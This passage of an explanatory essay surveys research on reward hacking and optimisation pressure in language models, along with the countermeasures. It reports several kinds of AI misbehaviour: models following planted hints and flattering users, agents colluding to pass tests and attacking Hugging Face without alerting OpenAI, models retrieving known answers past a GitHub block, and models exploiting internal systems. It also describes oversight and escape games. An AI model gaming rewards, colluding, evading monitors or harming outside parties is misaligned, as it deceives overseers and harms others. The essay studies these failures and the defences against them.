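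They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to write the prompts and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to follow them. Each of the three settings had a flawed reward:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the reward went to whoever followed the hint.
- **Selective flattery.** Users asked about a delusional idea. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI too much, but favoured sensible answers for sceptical users.
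- **Word chains.** The model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader read the criticism, so an honest list of flaws could lower the score.

In the first setting, a model that gets 80% of ordinary questions right and ignores the hints has a true reward of 0.8 but a proxy reward of 0.4, because it gets no proxy reward for the hinted half. If it always follows the hints, its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 0.4. With one of the best optimised prompts, the model got a proxy reward of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.39, and it hacked in every case where it could. The prompt included an instruction to pick the marked option whatever the facts.

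The search found this exploit easily. In the other two settings, it found an exploit much less often unless Biddulph and Carroll told the prompt-writing model to look for one. They suggest that alignment training had made those models less likely to propose cheating. If so, this kind of search differs from blind selection, such as the longer searches in SpecBench, because the prompt-writing model's values can restrain the search.

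The prompts usually described the exploit in plain words, so those instructions could be found and removed. In the word-chain setting, optimised prompts led to hacking in 47% of answers on average. Deleting the offending instructions reduced that to 25% and raised true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. However, the language model that edited the prompts had to be told which behaviour to look for. Given only a general definition of reward hacking, it reduced the rate only to 43%, because it did not flag an instruction to leave out criticism.

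Capability matters more here than in the previous cases. The prompt-writing model has to work out from a handful of scores what the grader rewards and explain it clearly enough for another model to act on. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to finish learning, but usually ended with a higher reward.

### Selection among many models

When developers copy the versions that do well and drop the rest, they apply pressure to a whole population. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this in a simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated "model" is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks in an alignment test and another for its true value. A belief counts as deceptive if it looks good but has negative true value. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the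 next generation.

If the two numbers follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

That is 25% for a test unrelated to true value and still about 10% for a good test with ρ = 0.8. After selection, the share averaged 35% with the unrelated test and was zero with a perfect test.

The strength of selection mattered much less than the quality of the test. As Eicher raised the selection strength from its lowest setting to its highest, populations settled faster, but the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. When random mutations kept supplying new beliefs, strong selection raised test scores a lot, while true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083.

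In another version of the simulation, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. The deceptive cluster made up 10% of beliefs at the start, and deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. Comparing these figures overstates the growth, because the second also counts deceptive beliefs from the other two clusters. The simulation mainly shows that an imperfect test can let harmful traits spread, but it can't show how often real developers' tests do so.

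Selection works on populations of real language models, at least in a very simple market. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and had to solve one arithmetic problem per round. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

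In one version of the market, agents earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Answers averaged 309 tokens in the first round. At that length, an agent would lose about 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth, while one that wrote 160 tokens per answer would last 17 rounds. After 25 rounds, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had dropped from 37% to 10%. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In a market that instead fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%.

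No agent knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned this. The market did not reward accuracy, and it penalised the written working that accuracy depended on. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that also rewarded accuracy, as most real customers would, though many buyers can't check the answers they pay for. Population-level selection needs no capability beyond a way to copy and vary the agents. A more capable model might even be less affected, if it could do the sums without writing out the steps.

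### Many agents at once

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was internally testing the cybersecurity skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the company ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and some may have been unsolvable. About 1,200 agents made contact with each other and worked together to get passing scores. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not involved in running the test.

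The pressure came from the scoring, and it was greatest where honest work failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computing power to spend on a task that might be impossible. This fits the earlier finding that models cheat more when it is hard or impossible to complete a task honestly.

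Contact with other agents added a pressure that a single agent would not have faced. Many agents recognised that attacking outside companies was not part of their assignment, but one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Axios reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did so. Training may also have strengthened the cooperation. Rogero points out that OpenAI kept training its models while they were successfully exploiting its internal systems, so that the training rewarded them for working together in this way.

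This incident required highly capable systems, whereas a chatbot can flatter users without being highly capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that concentrating on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable within six months. She argues that if they still try to score well by any means, they will look for whatever gaps remain. But the agents in this incident were capable, numerous and in contact with one another, they had large computing budgets, and OpenAI was running them without its usual production safeguards. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed.

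### New kinds of pressure and old ones at larger scale

Salespeople and politicians faced pressure to win approval and compete for audiences long before AI, as did the designers of recommendation systems. A language model lets one company apply these pressures across hundreds of millions of conversations, and a bad update reaches all its users within days. Population-level selection is also familiar from breeding and ordinary markets.

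The reuse of outputs is a newer source of pressure, and it can preserve a habit even after developers fix the reward that caused it. Prompt optimisation is a form of selection, which is an old process, but the searcher is new in that it can read the results and reason about the grader. Cooperation among agents is the clearest case of a new kind of source that depends on capability, since the agents have to understand one another's messages and divide up the work. Developers can also create a new source while trying to control the others, because training against a monitor can teach models to hide their misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

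These cases are good evidence that pressure now comes from more places, but they don't settle whether variety itself makes failures more severe. The GPT-4o update comes closest, because OpenAI thinks changes that looked fine individually did harm in combination. But OpenAI did not publish results for each combination, and adding a reward for approval may simply have increased the total pressure towards flattery. The survival rule in the meme market is ambiguous in the same way, because it gave agents a second reason to chase upvotes but also strengthened the first.

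A fair comparison would hold the total pressure constant and change only the number of sources. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a single flawed reward, another on a different flawed reward and a third on an equal mixture of the two, then compare the harm when each copy is the same distance from the original model. Two rewards that both favour flattery would reinforce each other. Two with unrelated flaws might do less damage together than either would alone, because exploiting one would not increase the score on the other.

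## Whether developers can limit the pressure and keep checks ahead of it

OpenAI could have avoided both the GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face by making different decisions. It chose to reward thumbs-up ratings and to give agents a great deal of time and computing power for tasks that might have been impossible. Researchers who think developers set the pressure cite choices like these. A model's capability doesn't determine how many answers developers sample from it, how long they run RL, or whether they leave the grader's files where the model can read them. In Thaman's tests, equally able models cheated at very different rates, and hardening the environment removed most of the cheating. On this view, if gaming has grown with capability, the cause is how companies train capable models, which they could change.

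To limit optimisation pressure and keep checks ahead of it, developers would need limits that don't waste most of a model's ability and graders that improve as fast as the models.

### Stopping early and penalising drift

The simplest way for a developer to limit the pressure is to stop training when true reward peaks, which keeps the whole gain. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* how little time there can be to do this. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 24,000 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward on problems without it. Under ordinary RL, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. True reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached 0 after two.

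The researchers could see the peak because they knew about the loophole and could close it for the test. A developer who doesn't know what the loophole is can't measure that curve. Stopping training also gives up anything the model would have later learned to do without the loophole, and other methods in the same experiment reached a peak as high as 0.541.

A KL penalty lets training continue but charges the model for moving away from its starting point. The developer maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

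π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) is its score and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was. With β = 0.217, for example, the limit is about 100 times.

The model in Deng and colleagues' ordinary RL run learned the exploit despite a KL penalty, but the penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.001. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to certainty produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. With that coefficient, the penalty is roughly 0.014 points, far less than the reward for a success. The run therefore provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

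A strong penalty holds back good answers too. At β = 0.217, an exploit that the model originally used once in a million attempts stays below one in 10,000, but a correct solution that it originally found once in 10,000 attempts stays below 1%. The penalty responds only to an answer's score and its original rarity, and a brilliant solution can match an exploit on both. (If scores are heavy-tailed and have no upper limit, even a small divergence leaves room for enormous proxy scores with no real gain.)

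### Quantilisation

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, a system designed to limit optimisation pressure through the way it chooses actions. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same job, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Write γ(a) for the ordinary probability of an action a, and P(a) for the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The top actions had a total probability of q, which now has to become 1, so each of them becomes 1/q times as likely. Every other action gets probability 0. Hence P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for all actions. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers forgot to put in the score. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

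Σ P(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

A quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times the ordinary expected cost, or 100 times for q = 0.01. If an ordinary trading decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion crash, its expected cost is $1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the crash on each decision, for an expected cost of at most $100,000. A maximiser has no such bound, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, however rare that action is in ordinary behaviour.

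How well a quantiliser does depends heavily on q. In the harmful form of the earlier scoring bug, the grader adds 100 points to one answer in 1,000, and those answers have a true value of −3. They make up a tenth of the top 1%, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one of them 10% of the time, and its average true value is about 2.1. With q = 0.001, it always picks one of them because they fill the whole top fraction, and the average is −3.

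Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The selected candidate can't do more harm than all n candidates together, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single randomly drawn candidate. Taylor proved that among methods with a given guarantee of this kind, quantilisation achieves the highest expected score. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages 2.67, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

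In exchange, the system gives up strategies that nobody would ordinarily try. MIRI acknowledges that this reduces the benefits of smarter-than-human systems along with the risks. A quantiliser that starts from the actions of ordinary cancer researchers would be very good at cancer research, but it would almost never find a cure that needs an idea almost none of them would have.

The guarantee also depends on the ordinary actions being fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* examines when that is a sensible assumption. If hidden effects can only do harm, and ordinary actions rarely do much of it, quantilisation gives the best guarantee available. If hidden losses can't exceed some fixed amount, a developer might as well maximise. If ordinary actions can have enormous hidden benefits as well as enormous hidden harms, these may normally cancel out, and a quantiliser could keep the harms and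 lose the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation is safe. The essay also warns against maximising a score minus a penalty for unusual actions, because such a system still settles on one action, which could be a terrible one. (The KL penalty above differs in that it applies to the whole distribution and so keeps the choices spread out.)

Repeated decisions weaken the bound. Each choice can become 100 times as likely, so a particular sequence of five choices can become 10 billion times as likely. If the harms of separate choices add up, the total still grows by a factor of at most 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under an assumption of this kind and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But the assumption fails when harmless-looking steps combine into something harmful, and a long project by an AI agent offers many chances for that.

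### Restricting what training can change

Inoculation prompting allows a model to learn to cheat but is meant to stop the cheating from spreading. Deng and colleagues instead try to keep training from moving the model towards the cheat at all. They treat the change in each weight matrix as a sum of separate directions, ordered by size. In a run without reward hacking, the main direction at step 80 had a similarity of about 0.8 to the main direction at step 20, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

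The method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions of change. During RL, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. Keeping fewer directions (a lower rank) makes the restriction tighter.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Penalty on large or unstable updates | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
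| Clean directions only, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Clean directions only, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Clean directions only, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In this experiment, the restriction did not reduce performance compared with ordinary RL, and it preserved almost all of the gain. The tightest version peaked slightly lower, at 0.522 instead of 0.541. But Deng and colleagues claim only that the restriction delays hacking. With ranks of 5 and 10, the model avoided hacking until about step 200. Their batch settings suggest that two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column probably stops just before hacking begins. The rank-1 version avoided hacking for the full 400 steps.

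The researchers call their study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole. The method also needs clean examples of the skill being taught. If no clean example teaches what a developer wants the model to learn, the restriction could block the useful change along with the harmful one.

### Whether graders can keep up

All these limits assume a fixed grader. With a better one, a developer could optimise harder at the same risk. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that the main obstacle to training agents with RL is often checking what they did, rather than their raw capability.

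*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, makes the stronger claim that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model it trains keeps improving. A good grader has to be usable at scale, faithful to what people want and hard to game, and each of the usual options lacks one of these qualities. Unit tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what users care about. AI judges scale well and are more faithful, but a model learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

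The team's earlier *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to repair software projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, where the real repairs were already public. The team removed the obvious links to those repairs from each project, but late in RL the model began reconnecting projects to GitHub or downloading their histories with general-purpose commands. The team couldn't cut off internet access, because legitimate work also requires downloading packages and reading documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the model why.

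Without the block, the model found more ways to retrieve the answers as it became more capable. When the block was in place, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during RL, and the team found through manual checks that cheating had effectively stopped. The longer attempts suggest that closing the shortcut redirected the pressure into honest work, as we would expect if the third position were right. But a keyword rule is easy to get round in principle, and Rogero reports that agents denied access to GitHub have looked for copies of the answers on other sites.

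In *The Verification Horizon*, the team replaced the fixed rule with a monitor that it kept updating. The monitor reads the full record of an attempt, including commands, network use and edits, and training penalises attempts that match a known pattern of cheating. After each round, an AI reviewer examines new attempts, especially successful ones, and the team adds any recurring trick to the list. The results on three versions of SWE-bench were:

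| Benchmark | Passed without triggering the monitor | Passed but triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% |

The first figure in each pair is for ordinary RL and the second for RL with the monitor. The improvement is very large, but the same monitor was used both in training and to measure cheating. A trick it misses would count as an honest pass, and training rewards the model for finding such tricks. An independent check on a sample of the "clean" passes would be more informative than the drop from 28.6% to 0.6%.

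Better AI can also provide better graders. One team trained a model to build web pages, using judges that looked only at code and screenshots. These judges gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote longer and longer code. The team then had a judge use each page in a real browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Code length stayed stable, and the model did better on test tasks. This kind of judge needs an AI that can plan how to use an unfamiliar page, so it wouldn't have been available a few years earlier.

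The paper's preferred source of feedback is users' reactions. The team extracted these from about 536,000 exchanges between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on these reactions raised scores on five internal benchmarks. According to the paper, such feedback is fairly hard to game because users care whether the result works. That may be true of senior engineers who can test the code, but the GPT-4o update shows that user feedback can encourage flattery when people ask for personal advice.

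Someone also has to notice a new trick before a monitor can catch it. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first passing messages through it and later controlling it as administrators, and the company found out only when the models crashed it. OpenAI patched the weaknesses, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

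### Overseeing a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They had language models play four oversight games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge has to decide which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

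They gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for its skill in each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)),

which is 50% for equal ratings and 9% for an overseer 400 points behind. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely better than tossing a coin, since the judge has only two options.

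Those estimates already assume that developers use the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Checking a model 400 points stronger in one step then works 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step works 76% of the time, and both work 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all of them work falls to 52%, because each extra step can also fail.

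The trends as general ability rises are more encouraging than the headline figures. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, general ability improved overseers more than it improved their opponents, so oversight would get easier if both sides advanced together. In Backdoor Code, it improved attackers more, because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot. The capability gap between overseer and opponent therefore matters more than the absolute level of capability, and developers have some control over that gap, since they can delay using a new model until they have a good overseer for it. It is unclear how well these results carry over to real oversight, because the models were playing roles in games, and Engels and colleagues note that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

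### AI systems as alignment researchers

Greater capability could strengthen the countermeasures more generally if AI systems did the alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested this on ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour and built on one another's results. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged general ability.

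The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On some of those failures, no human idea both worked and preserved general ability. Where one did, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat it. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

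Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical random error of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. The held-out benchmark is better evidence that the methods work than the comparison with people.

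These automated researchers also optimise benchmarks, so the original problem applies to them too. Methods they developed using only one benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each method on three to five benchmarks, using an average that falls to zero if any of them fails to improve. They also hid the test questions and had monitors read the agents' code for shortcuts. The approach worked with all these precautions, on failures that people already knew how to measure, and mostly on models far weaker than the agents. In the terms of the oversight games, the capability gap favoured the overseer. The study did not test agents trying to fix a model more capable than themselves.

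Another difficulty, raised in a comment on an essay by Jan Leike (discussed below), is that if copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake and approve one another's work. Human research corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes.

### Competition and harder tasks

Critics of the third position usually reply that developers could limit the pressure but won't. Companies gain customers by offering models that can do harder work, and RL is one of the main ways to build them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* concludes that scaling up training on agent tasks, rather than model size alone, is a key driver of ability in real coding work. The team also removed tasks that were too easy, so that RL could concentrate on failures the model could learn from. As the model improves, this filtering keeps training at the edge of its ability,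 where honest success is hardest and cheating brings the largest gain in reward. Capability and pressure therefore rise together, even though neither causes the other.

The monitor results show how competition can put developers who limit cheating at a disadvantage. Counting both honest and cheating passes, the Qwen model trained without the monitor averaged 68.8%, while the one trained with it averaged 61.1%. A company that reported only this raw pass rate would score almost 8 points lower if it trained with the monitor. Yet the monitored model solved about 50% more problems without detected cheating, so a customer who ran it on new work would probably prefer it. Competition gives companies a reason to remove the exploits that customers notice, but not the others.

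Some methods also have smaller drawbacks than others. Hardening environments, filtering out broken tasks and restricting updates to clean directions had few drawbacks or even improved real performance in these experiments, so even a selfish company has good reasons to adopt them. *The Verification Horizon* found that tasks the model never solved in training were much more likely to be defective, so removing them saves computing power as well as reducing the incentive to cheat. Quantilisation and strong KL penalties, by contrast, hold back the rare, high-scoring solutions that make a frontier model worth paying for. A company might adopt them for a few dangerous uses, but would be reluctant to use them everywhere unless its competitors did the same.

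### Two assessments from Anthropic

Two of Anthropic's alignment researchers have assessed how hard the remaining problem is, Evan Hubinger in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) and Leike in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026).

| | Leike | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | Much better aligned than in early 2025 | Mostly "pretty well aligned" |
| Effect of RL so far | Serious misbehaviour, which developers have managed to reduce while scaling up RL | Mainly brings out characters the model already contained |
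| Hardest remaining problem | Systems whose actions people can no longer understand | The same, along with goals formed by RL on long tasks in the real world |
| Automated alignment research | In sight, as a series of small improvements to present models | A good plan, but it may require solving some hard problems first |

They agree on most of the facts. Leike admits he was nervous in early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 habitually gamed its tests and o3 often lied. Over the next six months, Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, showed large improvements. Some fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, harmful actions by agents under pressure. Leike argues that developers only need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work of aligning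 a superintelligence. He argues that they can still check a model at that level.

Hubinger thinks developers have succeeded so far because they have faced the easy part of the problem, where people can still read what models do, recognise when it is wrong and correct it. In early 2024, Hubinger gave RL on long tasks a 20–25% chance of proving catastrophic, higher than for the other two routes to misaligned goals Hubinger considered. Running a company for years, for example, rewards acquiring money and influence. Enough training on such work might produce a schemer of the kind described earlier, and rewards based on results would no longer correct its goals. Hubinger thinks this route is still largely untested because developers have done little training of that kind, and warns that companies in a race might not give automated researchers enough time to solve the problem.

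Leike's evidence counts against the idea that more RL must make models less aligned, at least at Anthropic and at present levels. It is much weaker against Hubinger's main worry, because a fix that depends on people seeing the fault is little evidence about faults they can't see. The attack on Hugging Face came after both essays and doesn't fully match what either describes. The agents were trying to get passing scores, not long-term power, and left plenty of evidence of their actions, but OpenAI's checks still failed to stop them. People's ability to understand an agent's actions only helps if a person or monitor checks the right actions in time.

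Greater effort on safety could substantially reduce the risk from misalignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". His estimate assumes political will that competing companies can't supply by themselves.
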